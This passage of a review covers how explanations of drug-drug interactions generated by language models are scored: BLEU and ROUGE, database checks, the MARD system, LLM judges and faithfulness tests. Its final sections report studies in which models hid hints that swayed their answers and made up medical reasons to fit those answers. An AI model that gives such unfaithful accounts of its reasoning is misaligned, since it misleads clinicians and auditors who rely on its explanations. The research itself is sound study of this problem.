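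For models trained on DDInter, they first found the stock text with the smallest Levenshtein distance from the generated one, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They then assigned a DrugBank type, based on which types tend to go with which DDInter texts.

Because the method tolerates small differences in wording, it can miss a reversal of the two drugs' roles. If an explanation mentions each drug once, swapping "DRUG1" and "DRUG2" changes only two characters. Unless DDInter has a stock text for the reverse interaction, the program could easily match the reversed explanation to the correct text and count its type as right.

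The table shows the results for ExDDI-MT, the version with a jointly trained classifier and decoder, on DDInter.

| Measure | Both drugs known | One unseen | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no accuracy | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Type accuracy | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Type, macro-averaged F1 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The three measures give different results because they differ in difficulty and in how they weight interaction types. Random guessing gets half of the yes/no answers right, but predicting the type means choosing from an average of 96 types in the test set with two unseen drugs. Type accuracy depends mostly on the common types, while macro-averaged F1 weights every type equally.

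Suppose 90 of 100 interactions belong to one type and the other ten each have their own. A model that always predicts the common type is 90% accurate. Its F1 is 0.95 for that type and zero for the other ten, so its macro-average F1 is only 0.09. ExDDI-MT's accuracy of 0.53 and macro-average F1 of 0.16 suggest that it also succeeds mostly on common types, though to a lesser degree.

The type scores may also show how often a correct label came with the wrong kind of explanation. Sun and colleagues don't state which pairs these scores cover, but it is probably only the interactions that a model detected. With DrugBank examples and known drugs, GPT-3.5 detected 24% of the interactions, yet its type accuracy was 45%, which would be impossible if every missed interaction counted as a wrong type.

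If missed interactions did not count as errors, about 47% of ExDDI-MT's correct "interaction" labels for two unseen drugs came with an explanation of the wrong type, compared with 5% for two known drugs. The 47% would fall to about 15% if missed interactions did count. The higher figure fits better with the small hand-graded sample, which also had many mismatched explanations for unseen drugs. Neither figure is an exact error rate for explanations, because the types are coarse and overlap.

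Text scores can stay fairly high even when most of the predicted types are wrong. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MecDDI with two unseen drugs, ROUGE-L was 0.62 but type accuracy was 0.44. In a harder test, where the unseen drugs also had unfamiliar molecular skeletons, ROUGE-L was 0.46 and type accuracy was 0.22. If the texts with the right type matched their references almost perfectly, the texts with the wrong type must have averaged about 0.3 in both tests.

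MecDDI's explanations use fixed phrasing, so a wrong explanation can still closely match the reference text. The text for clarithromycin and simvastatin is "Decreased metabolism of Simvastatin caused by Clarithromycin mediated inhibition of CYP450 enzyme." Replacing "decreased" with "increased" and "inhibition" with "induction" reverses the effect on simvastatin, but the altered sentence still has a ROUGE-L score of 0.83 against the original.

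### When the reference is incomplete

For diazoxide and ertugliflozin, the reference, DDInter, gives lowered blood pressure as the problem, while the model gives raised blood sugar. The model's mechanism is also documented. PDR's *Steglatro*, a drug-reference entry for ertugliflozin under its brand name, lists an interaction with diazoxide and advises close monitoring because diazoxide raises blood sugar, mainly by stopping the pancreas from releasing insulin. The entry doesn't mention blood pressure. A grader using PDR as the reference would have accepted the model's mechanism and might have rejected DDInter's.

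MecDDI's *Details of Drug* page for diazoxide doesn't include ertugliflozin. It lists three closely related diabetes drugs under lowered blood pressure, and others, such as metformin and sitagliptin, under weakened diabetes treatment. Both effects are plausible for ertugliflozin, and a complete explanation would include both, so the generated text is better described as true but incomplete. The omission could matter because PDR rates the blood-sugar interaction as minor, while MecDDI rates the blood-pressure interaction with the related drugs as moderate.

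A reference can also be too vague to show whether an explanation is right. Wang and colleagues present their system's explanation for the HIV drugs ritonavir and cobicistat as a success because it reproduced the DDInter text exactly. That text is about antiretroviral drugs in general and says they may increase or reduce cobicistat levels. The generated explanation therefore gets a perfect score without specifying which happens with ritonavir.

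Using several references for each drug pair would help when one reference omits a mechanism. BLEU already accepts multiple references, because translators can render the same sentence in different ways. For drug interactions, a second reference would need to come from a different database, since rewording the DDInter text would not add the missing mechanism.

### When databases disagree

Databases differ in their labels as well as in the mechanisms they give. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* compared Drugs.com and WebMD on 19,652 pairs of a cardiovascular drug and another drug. The two sites' entries matched for 77.2% of the pairs, but in 90.6% of those matches neither site listed an interaction. Among the roughly 5,900 pairs for which at least one site listed an interaction, the severity ratings matched for only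 24%.

A model that reproduced Drugs.com perfectly would therefore score 77% against WebMD, and only 24% on the pairs that matter most.

Severity ratings differ between drug databases even for interactions of great interest to doctors. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Micromedex rated 61% of 107 interactions as major, compared with 22% for Drugs.com and 16% for Lexicomp. A model that copied every Lexicomp rating would get at least 48 of the 107 wrong if graded against Micromedex.

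Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the rating scales. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compared three databases used in Switzerland, which divide risk into four, five and six levels. The researchers had to convert the ratings to a common scale before comparing them.

Coverage is a separate problem, and it can be severe where there is little research. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* examined 120 herb-drug combinations in four databases. For 104 of the combinations, only one of the four databases flagged an interaction, and all four did so for just two. Pairs of ordinary drugs have been studied more, so this rate probably doesn't apply to them.

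Sun and colleagues reduced the problem for yes/no labels by using only pairs on which DDInter and DrugBank agree. But two databases can agree that drugs interact and still give different mechanisms. A high score on DDInter shows that a model reproduces DDInter's entries well, but how accurate the model is about the drugs depends on the quality of those entries.

### What the scores are good for

Researchers have some reason to use these metrics for medical text. *MEDEC* (2024), another test of error correction in clinical notes, uses ROUGE-1, BERTScore and a related metric because a 2023 study found that they correlated highly with human judgment.

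More recent results for BLEU and ROUGE-L are weaker. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) compared scores from both metrics with clinicians' ratings of reports on CBCT scans, a kind of three-dimensional X-ray. The table gives the size of the Spearman correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. It leaves out the minus signs in the published values, which are negative presumably because lower numbers meant better ratings.

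| Clinicians' judgment | Correlation with BLEU and ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Preferred report | 0.53–0.56 |
| Clinical use | 0.48–0.49 |
| Medical safety | 0.45–0.48 |
| Coherence | 0.44–0.50 |
| Factual consistency | 0.43–0.45 |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 means that the metric and the clinicians would rank two randomly chosen reports in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study concludes that the metrics are useful for quick estimates of preference and completeness, but experts still need to judge safety and correctness.

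The correlation could be lower for drug interactions. A scan report that leaves out a finding also leaves out words, which lowers its score, but an explanation that reverses an interaction can use all the same words as the reference, so its score may stay high. It is also common for a correct explanation to score low. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) notes that two statements with the same clinical meaning can have very low BLEU and ROUGE scores.

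This makes the metrics especially unsuitable for comparing a model trained on database texts with a general language model that words its explanations differently. GPT-3.5's BLEU of 0.14 partly reflects its many wrong labels, but a newer model that explained every interaction correctly could also score poorly if its wording differed from DDInter's.

Some researchers now also score specific facts. *ViBMR* (2026), a study of brain-scan reports in Vietnamese, uses BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. It also extracts findings, such as the abnormality and the side of the brain, from the generated and reference reports and calculates an F1 score from the findings that match.

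A similar method for drug interactions could extract the inhibitor, the enzyme and the drug whose level rises, then score each explanation by the share of these that match the reference. The reversed clarithromycin explanation would match only on the enzyme and score 0.33, while the correct rewording "simvastatin levels rise because clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4" would score 1. This would remove much of the effect of wording, but explanations would still lose points for giving true mechanisms that the reference leaves out.

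Similarity scores work best for comparing versions of the same system on the same data. If a change in training cuts BLEU from 0.94 to 0.80, something has probably gone wrong, and a developer can detect the problem within minutes. The drop from 0.94 with known drugs to 0.23 with unseen ones is too large to be explained by wording, since the same models wrote both sets of texts in the same style.

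The scores can also help researchers decide which explanations experts should read. Low-scoring explanations are likely to include serious errors and true mechanisms missing from the database. But experts also need to read a random sample of high-scoring ones, because these can include reversed explanations.

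## Can a database or another model check an explanation?

Checking an explanation's claims against a database should catch swapped drug roles that similarity scores miss. If the database lists clarithromycin as a CYP3A4 inhibitor and simvastatin only as a drug that CYP3A4 breaks down, a program can reject an explanation that swaps the two roles, with no need for a human grader. Researchers can also have another model grade each explanation.

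Both methods are practical to use on every explanation, but neither can establish that an explanation is true. A database check covers only the facts in the database, and model judges often give higher ratings than experts do.

### Four tests for each step

Free text is hard to check against a database, because a program first has to work out what the text claims. Riyazat and colleagues avoid this problem in their MARD system by restricting what the model can write.

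For each drug pair, a program collects facts, mostly from DrugBank, into a pool. The pool lists which of the main enzymes and transporters each drug blocks or depends on, the proteins it acts on, its drug class and its half-life. It also includes four measures of how similar the two drugs are, and the five most similar known pairs with their interaction types. It leaves out the accepted answer for the pair itself.

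The model then writes three to eight reasoning steps. Each step must cite facts from the pool by identifier and state which drug acts on the other. The final answer gives one of seven mechanism families, one of 147 subtypes, the direction of the interaction and a summary of up to 80 words. The model can also decline to answer.

In the earlier example, the pool lists CYP3A4 as an enzyme that voriconazole blocks and that breaks down axitinib. The model's explanation cites CYP3A4, both of these roles, and a known interaction between voriconazole and a cancer drug similar to axitinib. It concludes that voriconazole slows the metabolism of axitinib.

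A program applies four tests to each step, and the step passes only if it meets all of them.

| Test | Why the example passes | An error the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every citation is in the pool | The pool contains both enzyme roles | A real fact that is irrelevant to the claim |
| The direction is consistent | Voriconazole acts on axitinib | Voriconazole speeds up the breakdown of axitinib |
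| The mechanism family is consistent | The claim is about metabolism | An enzyme that plays only a minor part |
| The enzyme entry is true of the drug | DrugBank lists voriconazole as a CYP3A4 inhibitor | An inhibitor too weak to matter |

None of the tests, as Riyazat and colleagues describe them, checks whether metabolism goes up or down. A step that gets the direction wrong could still cite the right facts, name the right drug as the cause and belong to the right family, so it would apparently pass.

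The tests don't cover the clinical consequence either. In Riyazat and colleagues' example explanation for clarithromycin and simvastatin, the summary correctly warns of muscle damage, but a summary that warned of kidney stones instead would do equally well on these tests.

The direction and family tests are also weaker for new drug pairs. In training, they appear to compare each step with DrugBank's accepted answer. When there is no accepted answer, a program can only compare the steps with the model's own conclusion. An explanation that passes is then consistent with that conclusion, but both could be wrong.

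### Real citations, wrong mechanisms

Riyazat and colleagues checked 73,509 citations and found 23 that were not in the pool. All 23 were identifiers that DrugBank had retired in April 2026, so the model had not invented them. That is a rate of 0.00031, or about 1 in 3,200, although the paper reports 0.00037.

The model was much less reliable about the mechanisms themselves.

| Test | Citations missing from the pool | Mechanism family right | Context-support score |
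|---|---|---|---|
| Random division of pairs | 0.1% | 52.2% | 0.475 |
| New drugs | 0.03% | 50.5% | 0.464 |
| Novel pairs | 0.04% | 51.0% | 0.427 |

The seven families were about equally common in these tests, so random guessing would have been right about 14% of the time. The model did far better, but about half of its answers were wrong, even though nearly all of its citations were real.

The context-support score should show whether the citations back up the answer, but it has two incompatible definitions in the paper. In the glossary, it is the share of citations that appear in the pool, which would put it above 0.99. In the appendix of formulas, it is the share of claims about the mechanism family that at least one citation in the pool supports. Only the second definition can fit scores of 0.43 to 0.48.

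By that definition, fewer than half of the claims had support. But the paper doesn't explain how the program decides whether a citation supports a claim. The score may also partly measure the accuracy of the answers. In the random division, the score was 0.23 for interactions that affect a drug's distribution in the body, where 26% of answers were right, and 0.71 for general adverse effects, where 77% were right.

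A claim can be false even when its citation is real. Riyazat and colleagues present as a success one explanation, about probenecid and the breast cancer drug fulvestrant, that may cite only real facts and still reach a false conclusion. According to the explanation, CYP3A4 breaks down fulvestrant and probenecid increases the activity of CYP3A4, so probenecid speeds up the breakdown of fulvestrant.

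The US prescribing information for fulvestrant, which the online database DrugCentral reproduces, suggests otherwise. CYP3A4 does break down fulvestrant in laboratory tests. But in drug interaction studies, neither ketoconazole, which strongly blocks the enzyme, nor rifampin, which strongly increases its activity, changed how the body handles fulvestrant. The document doesn't mention probenecid, but probenecid is unlikely to have an effect that rifampin lacks. Riyazat and colleagues used this explanation as an example of a good answer in training.

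Rules for spotting warning signs in a finished explanation were also tested. About 49% of all answers in this test were wrong, so answers with a useful warning sign should be wrong much more often than that.

| Warning sign | Cases | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports low confidence but answers anyway | 400 | 90.2% |
| It notes a gap in the evidence but answers anyway | 138 | 87.0% |
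| It answers "metabolism" without an enzyme that links the two drugs | 174 | 62.6% |
| Its conclusion is speculative | 1,836 | 52.0% |

The most useful rules detect answers that already contain signs of missing evidence. The rule based on pharmacology is much less informative. When Riyazat and colleagues generated three answers per drug pair and kept the one with the fewest warning signs, macro-averaged F1 rose only from 0.527 to 0.540. Always picking the best of the three would have given 0.591.

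### Mechanisms missing from the database

Riyazat and colleagues acknowledge that DrugBank limits their method. Every citation has to match a DrugBank entry, so the model can't describe a mechanism that DrugBank doesn't record, and a program would have no entry to check it against. They blame the poor results for distribution interactions on sparse data in DrugBank. Of the 147 subtypes, 127 have fewer than 50 known pairs.

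For some pairs, the pool contains almost nothing. In one failure, all 11 parts of the pool were empty for the stimulant mephedrone and the antipsychotic mosapramine. The model wrote that it had no evidence but still predicted adverse effects.

An entry can also be true but not detailed enough. A yes-or-no entry for an enzyme doesn't record how strongly a drug affects the enzyme or whether the effect matters in patients, and this missing detail is probably why the fulvestrant explanation goes wrong. The pool also has no field for how much of a drug enters the blood, which is the decisive fact about retapamulin, the skin ointment in the reversed example from ExDDI.

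Prescribing information and case reports contain many of the missing details, but Riyazat and colleagues note that most claims in these sources are not in a form that a program can match exactly.

Fixed rules that check prescriptions, rather than explanations, can also be right about the drugs but miss something that matters for the patient. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician agreed that action was needed in 51 of 73 cases flagged by prescribing-safety rules. The clinician agreed in all nine cases of a patient with a stomach ulcer taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, but in only seven of ten cases of a patient taking warfarin with an antibiotic.

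### Checking a molecule with chemistry software

Software can calculate some facts about a drug from its structure, without a database entry. Cook and Masala (2026) used this approach in *Trustworthy Molecular AI* to check descriptions of single molecules. Their study is not about drug interactions, but Sun and colleagues built ExDDI from one of its three models, MolT5.

The models described 451 antibacterial compounds from their SMILES strings. A program extracted structural claims, such as "contains hydroxyl group", from each description, and the chemistry toolkit RDKit checked whether the molecule had those features. Other programs checked the grammar and looked up the technical terms in DrugBank.

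LLaMA 3.1's description of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, received a perfect grammar score of 1.000 but identified the molecule as formaldehyde. TxGemma, a model for drug research, identified the molecule correctly and scored 0.808 for grammar.

RDKit also showed how far off the models' numbers were. A molecule's logP describes how much more readily it dissolves in a fatty solvent than in water, and each unit is a factor of ten. TxGemma gave a logP value in 94% of its descriptions, and those values were off by an average of 2.6 units, or a factor of nearly 400.

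This method works because a molecule's structure determines whether it has a hydroxyl group. RDKit can't check in the same way whether the molecule blocks CYP3A4 in a patient, because that takes experiments to establish.

Looking up terms in DrugBank is a much weaker check. The score is the share of technical terms in the description that also appear in the relevant DrugBank texts. "Simvastatin blocks CYP3A4, so clarithromycin rises" reverses the two drugs' roles but could still score 100%, because the score only measures whether the terms appear. Cook and Masala also warn that a program can extract a claim incorrectly, in which case the later checks test the wrong claim. They don't report how many structural claims were false or compare the program's results with chemists' judgments.

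### Judges that agree with each other

A model used as a judge can process ordinary prose and use information beyond a fixed set of facts. Riyazat and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 grade explanations of 200 drug pairs without being told which model had written them. The judges scored six qualities from 0 to 8, and none graded its own explanations. The table shows the overall average, the scores for two of the qualities, and the judges' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha).

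| | MARD | Claude | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims are correct | 7.17 | 7.96 | 7.80 | 7.69 |
| Citations are in the pool | 7.29 | 7.89 | 7.78 | 7.15 |
| Average of all six qualities | 6.80 | 7.94 | 7.57 | 7.39 |
| Agreement between judges | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

These scores are surprisingly high. MARD's score of 7.17 out of 8 suggests that about 90% of its claims were correct, but it named the wrong mechanism family about half the time. Claude's explanations got nearly full marks, but its macro-averaged F1 for the mechanism family was only 0.49 to 0.56 in a separate comparison on about 500 pairs per test.

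Both sets of results could be right, since a good explanation can end in an answer that is scored as wrong, as happened once with voriconazole and axitinib. But the judges may also have accepted false claims. An expert check could have shown which happened, but Riyazat and colleagues don't report one.

The judges also seem to have been unreliable at checking whether each citation appeared in the pool, which a simple program can do. Their average of 7.29 for MARD suggests that about 9% of citations were missing, but the program found fewer than 0.1% missing in a much larger set.

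The judges' agreement was low except on Claude's explanations. Their agreement on GPT-4o's was close to chance, although alpha, the measure of agreement, can be low partly because most scores are close together.

Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi (2026), in *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs*, used a more careful protocol and got much better agreement. Their system explains why a drug treats a disease, not why two drugs interact. Each explanation is a network of links from the drug through proteins and biological processes to the disease.

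GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B graded the networks for 15 drug-disease pairs on five qualities, including biological plausibility and completeness. They received reference material from DrugBank and a database of curated mechanisms. Each model graded every network three times, with the network's parts in a different order each time, because order can affect a model's answer.

Jakhar and colleagues also took the judge's uncertainty into account. They used the probability *p*(*k*) that the judge gave to each score *k* from 1 to 5 and calculated an expected score:

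$$E[s] = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

A judge that assigns 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 3 contributes 3.6. The final score is the average of all nine gradings.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical. It was 0.98 to 0.99 across the three orders and 0.946 across the three judges. The 0.946 is the reliability of the three judges' average score. For a single judge, the standard conversion gives about 0.85, which is still high.

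But the same three models had guided the search for explanations, so a mechanism that scored well during the search would probably score well again, whether or not it was true. Jakhar and colleagues don't report a comparison with expert grades.

Jakhar and colleagues also compared different networks for the same drug and disease. In 49% of the comparisons, the two networks shared less than half of their links but scored within half a point of each other. They take this as a sign that several mechanisms can be equally defensible. It could also mean the judges can't distinguish a true mechanism from one that merely sounds plausible.

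### Do the judges agree with experts?

Most comparisons between model judges and experts use physicians as the experts and cover medical text other than explanations of drug interactions. There appears to be no published comparison in which pharmacists grade such explanations.

The general results look encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found ten studies that reported Cohen's kappa between a model judge and human experts, with values from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model judge and physicians used the same explicit categories to classify answers to patients' questions about surgery. The judge agreed with the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

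How well model judges agree with human reviewers depends on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Physicians agreed with each other about as poorly on the reasoning tasks, so some of the disagreement is due to the difficulty of the questions. Explaining a drug interaction probably falls between the two kinds of task, since it involves a few well-defined claims and some inference.

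Judges may also be better at spotting false statements than missing ones. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* graded answers to questions about eye problems. Kappa between the judge and a senior ophthalmologist was 0.79 for accuracy but only 0.44 for completeness, while kappa between the ophthalmologist and a trainee was 0.66 and 0.57, respectively. A judge with this weakness could approve an explanation that correctly names CYP3A4 but omits that the drug barely enters the blood.

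These figures often have little validation behind them. In the review of 49 studies, 13 involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. GPT models served as judges in 36 studies. A judge and the model it grades may have been trained on much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. If both have learned that any two drugs linked by CYP3A4 must interact, the judge will approve the fulvestrant explanation.

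High average agreement can also hide serious problems. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on German hospital texts that clinical experts had already graded. For each type of task, they then chose a judge that agreed relatively well with the experts and worked out what would have changed if that judge had replaced them.

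The judge gave a different rating in 57.2% of cases and picked a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts. In patient letters, it found 90% of the errors that an expert had rated as major or critical, the best result among the models and prompts tested. The lowest result was 13%, from a model with special medical training.

Detailed instructions didn't reliably improve the model judges' ratings. When Pakull and colleagues added rules for applying each criterion, the judges' ratings of hospital reports and nursing notes moved further from the experts'. Worked examples brought some judges' ratings closer. A rubric for drug interactions that works well for pharmacists may therefore not work for a model, so researchers have to test it separately with the model.

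### Leniency, fluency and length

Judges that disagree with experts are often too generous. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 answers, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, a judge's average scores were 0.1 to 0.5 points above those of rheumatologists on a three-point scale, though the study covered only ten cases. But the judge of surgical answers was, overall, neither more nor less favorable than the physicians.

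In the German audit, the judge rated the accuracy of hospital reports too high far more often than too low, a difference of 64 percentage points. If judges overrate explanations of drug interactions to the same degree, they will underestimate how often a correct label comes with a wrong explanation.

Fluent writing may be part of the reason. The experts in the German audit preferred human-written discharge summaries to model-written ones in 84.6% of comparisons, but the judge preferred them in only 66.3%. One of the six models had written the model-generated summaries, but other models favored those summaries more strongly than it did, so simple self-preference can't explain the result. Pakull and colleagues attribute it to a shared preference for features typical of model-written text.

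*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review, describes two studies in which models also scored clinical guidelines higher than human appraisers did. The models sometimes credited a guideline with meeting a requirement when it didn't give the relevant details. A model could be similarly lenient with an explanation that has the standard form (an inhibitor, an enzyme, a rise in drug levels) but names the wrong enzyme.

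Evidence is mixed on whether graders favour longer answers. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found this bias and a 2025 study that found none. The 2025 study also found that grading instructions written for each question worked better than general ones. Only one of the 49 medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed had tested for length bias.

Riyazat and colleagues told their judges that length was not a sign of quality and required them to confirm in writing that they had considered it. Every judge did so in a sample of 50 responses, but this shows only that they followed the instruction to write the confirmation. The weak correlation between length and score (0.124) is better evidence that length had little effect on the scores. A direct test would be to pad the same explanation with true but irrelevant facts and see whether its score rises.

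### Giving the judge a source

A judge model relies less on its own knowledge when it has a reliable document to check against. *FDARxBench* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to grade answers to questions about FDA drug labels, the official prescribing documents. The judge received the question, a reference answer taken from the label and the model's answer. An answer counted as correct only if it included all the clinically important information, didn't contradict the reference and added no unsupported clinical claims. A judge given the prescribing information for fulvestrant would have good grounds to reject the explanation that passed the DrugBank tests.

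As in other comparisons with a reference, the judge may reject a true mechanism that the document leaves out. *FDARxBench* uses the judge in place of human graders and compares its verdicts with theirs in a separate study.

It also helps to judge an explanation's correctness separately from the sources that support it. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) presents a test of drug-information systems in which judges score only factual correctness and separate measures cover source quality. The two judges come from model families that none of the tested systems use, which reduces the risk of self-preference, but they can still make the same mistakes as those systems.

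Pakull and colleagues suggest using judges to select texts for experts to review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations are wrong. A judge that finds 90% of the wrong ones and also flags 20% of the correct ones would send 270 explanations to the experts. The remaining 730 would include 10 wrong ones, an error rate of 1.4% instead of 10%. A judge that found only 13% of the wrong ones would miss 87.

A judge model can reduce the grading experts do only if its error rates for drug interactions are known, and those rates could be higher for unfamiliar drugs than for well-known pairs. Experts therefore also need to grade a random sample of the explanations the judge accepts.

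## Does the explanation show what the prediction was based on?

A true explanation can still be unfaithful, because a model can predict the label without using the mechanism and then reproduce the mechanism from pharmacology texts in its training data. Checking the mechanism against a database doesn't show whether this happened.

Whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the prediction was based on, matters little for a known pair, because a pharmacist can look up the mechanism. For a new drug there may be nothing to check the explanation against, so the reader has to rely on the model's record with older drugs. Suppose a model predicts that a new antibiotic will raise simvastatin levels by blocking CYP3A4. If the model works from enzyme data, its past successes with CYP3A4 inhibitors are evidence that this prediction is also right. If it works from chemical resemblance,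 they are weak evidence, because the new antibiotic might resemble clarithromycin without blocking the enzyme. Faithfulness also matters to anyone who audits a model for shortcuts, because a model that uses a shortcut can still give a pharmacologically sound explanation.

Reading an explanation isn't enough to tell what the prediction was based on, because a model can write steps that lead to an answer it would have given without them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, recommends measuring faithfulness in a separate experiment that changes the model's input, instead of scoring it from the text. Riyazat and colleagues had model judges score it from the text. MARD's faithfulness averaged 6.05 out of 8, the lowest of its six quality scores, and Claude's averaged 7.91. But the judges could assess only whether the answer followed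 from the steps.

Human readers face the same problem. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors for Complex Computational Phenotyping*, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025) had three small language models classify hospital patients by the breathing support they had received. Two reviewers read correct answers and looked for unacknowledged, illogical shortcuts. They found unfaithful reasoning in all three models, but their agreement on which responses contained it was generally poor.

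### Five tests for a drug pair

Suppose a model receives a list of enzyme facts, predicts that clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels, and gives CYP3A4 as the reason. The table lists five ways to test that explanation.

| Change | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the CYP3A4 facts from the input | The model drops the prediction or becomes less confident | It makes the same prediction with the same confidence |
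| Alter a reasoning step to "clarithromycin speeds up CYP3A4" | The answer changes to a fall in simvastatin | The answer is still a rise |
| Add a misleading hint that the drugs don't interact | The label stays the same, or it changes and the explanation mentions the hint | The label changes, and the explanation gives only pharmacological reasons |
| Swap the order of the drugs | Clarithromycin still acts on simvastatin | The label changes, or simvastatin now acts on clarithromycin |
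| State that clarithromycin leaves CYP3A4 alone in certain patients | The model withdraws the prediction for them or gives another route | It still predicts a rise caused by blocked CYP3A4 |

A label may change only because the altered input looks unlike anything in the training data, so researchers need a control, such as removing an enzyme unrelated to the drug pair from the input. If removing the unrelated enzyme changes the label just as often, the model isn't responding to the pharmacology. Researchers should also repeat the original question, since some models give different answers to the same prompt.

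Passing one test doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful either. A model that answers "interaction" for every pair gives the same label when the two drugs are swapped. A model that has memorized a famous pair can ignore the enzyme facts and still not follow a misleading hint.

### Hints that explanations leave out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that details in a prompt could steer a language model's answer without appearing in its explanation. That year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that its influence on the answer varied widely between tasks. By 2025, developers had trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic researchers reported in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* that these models also often failed to mention hints they had used. According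 to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, another 2025 study, by Arcuschin and colleagues, found that models made up explanations to fit their answers even with ordinary prompts that contained no hints, at rates that varied widely between models.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied the hint test to medicine. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a line stating that a particular option was correct. The table shows the results when the line named a wrong option.

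| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy | 65 points | 69 points | 74 points |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

A model might reasonably treat the hint as information from the user, so following it isn't unfaithful in itself. The explanations were unfaithful because they gave medical reasons for an option that the model usually hadn't chosen without the hint. Afolabi and colleagues detected mentions of the hint by matching set phrases, so they may have missed some subtle ones. Claude's greater openness didn't make it more accurate, but it would have alerted a reader to about half of the cases.

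A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to all three worked examples was option B, the models wrongly chose B on the test question only 1–2% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues contrast this with Turpin and colleagues' finding that older models were biased towards an answer's position. Faithfulness results can therefore go out of date, so developers need to repeat the tests on the model they are using.

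The result also depends on which part of the output researchers examine. A reasoning model usually produces long working notes and then a short answer, and the explanation a doctor reads is normally in the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the notes and answers of reasoning models from several developers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its notes but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These rates are approximate because they come from keyword matching, but the gap is far too large to be a counting error.

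Estimates of faithfulness also depend on the grader. In the same study, a model judge put overall faithfulness at 69.7%, while keyword matching combined with another model put it at 82.6%. The two methods differed most, by 43 points, on hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. A doctor would give this kind of hint by writing "I'm fairly sure these are safe together" before asking about a drug pair.

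### Removing evidence and planting reasons

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether models needed the evidence they cited. They had each model list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that supported each step. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

The other 90% of the steps may still have played a part. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited syndrome. A model could use all three clues and still get the answer if one were removed. Drug pairs have the same problem if the input lists CYP3A4 for both drugs and also includes a similar pair with the same mechanism. A fair test would remove all the evidence for CYP3A4 at once.

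In Afolabi and colleagues' study, removing evidence slightly lowered accuracy for all three models, so it harmed more answers than it improved. Yet they also conclude that it improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they take as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT started with only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so a few corrections produced a high rate.

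Researchers can also plant a false reason in a model's written reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which Einstein belongs in the answer but the planted text gives a reason to leave him out. Some planted reasons are extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others are plausible, such as pseudo-scientific groups misusing his name. The results show that the written reasoning can influence the answer, as a faithful explanation requires, while the model's later account still hides the reason.

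### Whether a model uses the enzyme it receives

Liang and colleagues ran some of the most careful removal tests for drug interactions. They replaced either the drug names or the database entries, such as enzymes and targets, with placeholders in the input to the small fine-tuned language model from their ColdDDI tests. Their models returned only labels, but the results show whether an explanation based on a shared enzyme could have been faithful. The table shows the change in AUC for pairs in which both drugs were new.

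| Type of interaction | Database entries hidden | Drug names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacokinetic, shared link listed | −0.080 | +0.015 |
| Pharmacodynamic, shared link listed | −0.029 | −0.006 |
| Pharmacokinetic, no shared link listed | +0.004 | −0.044 |
| Pharmacodynamic, no shared link listed | −0.016 | −0.034 |

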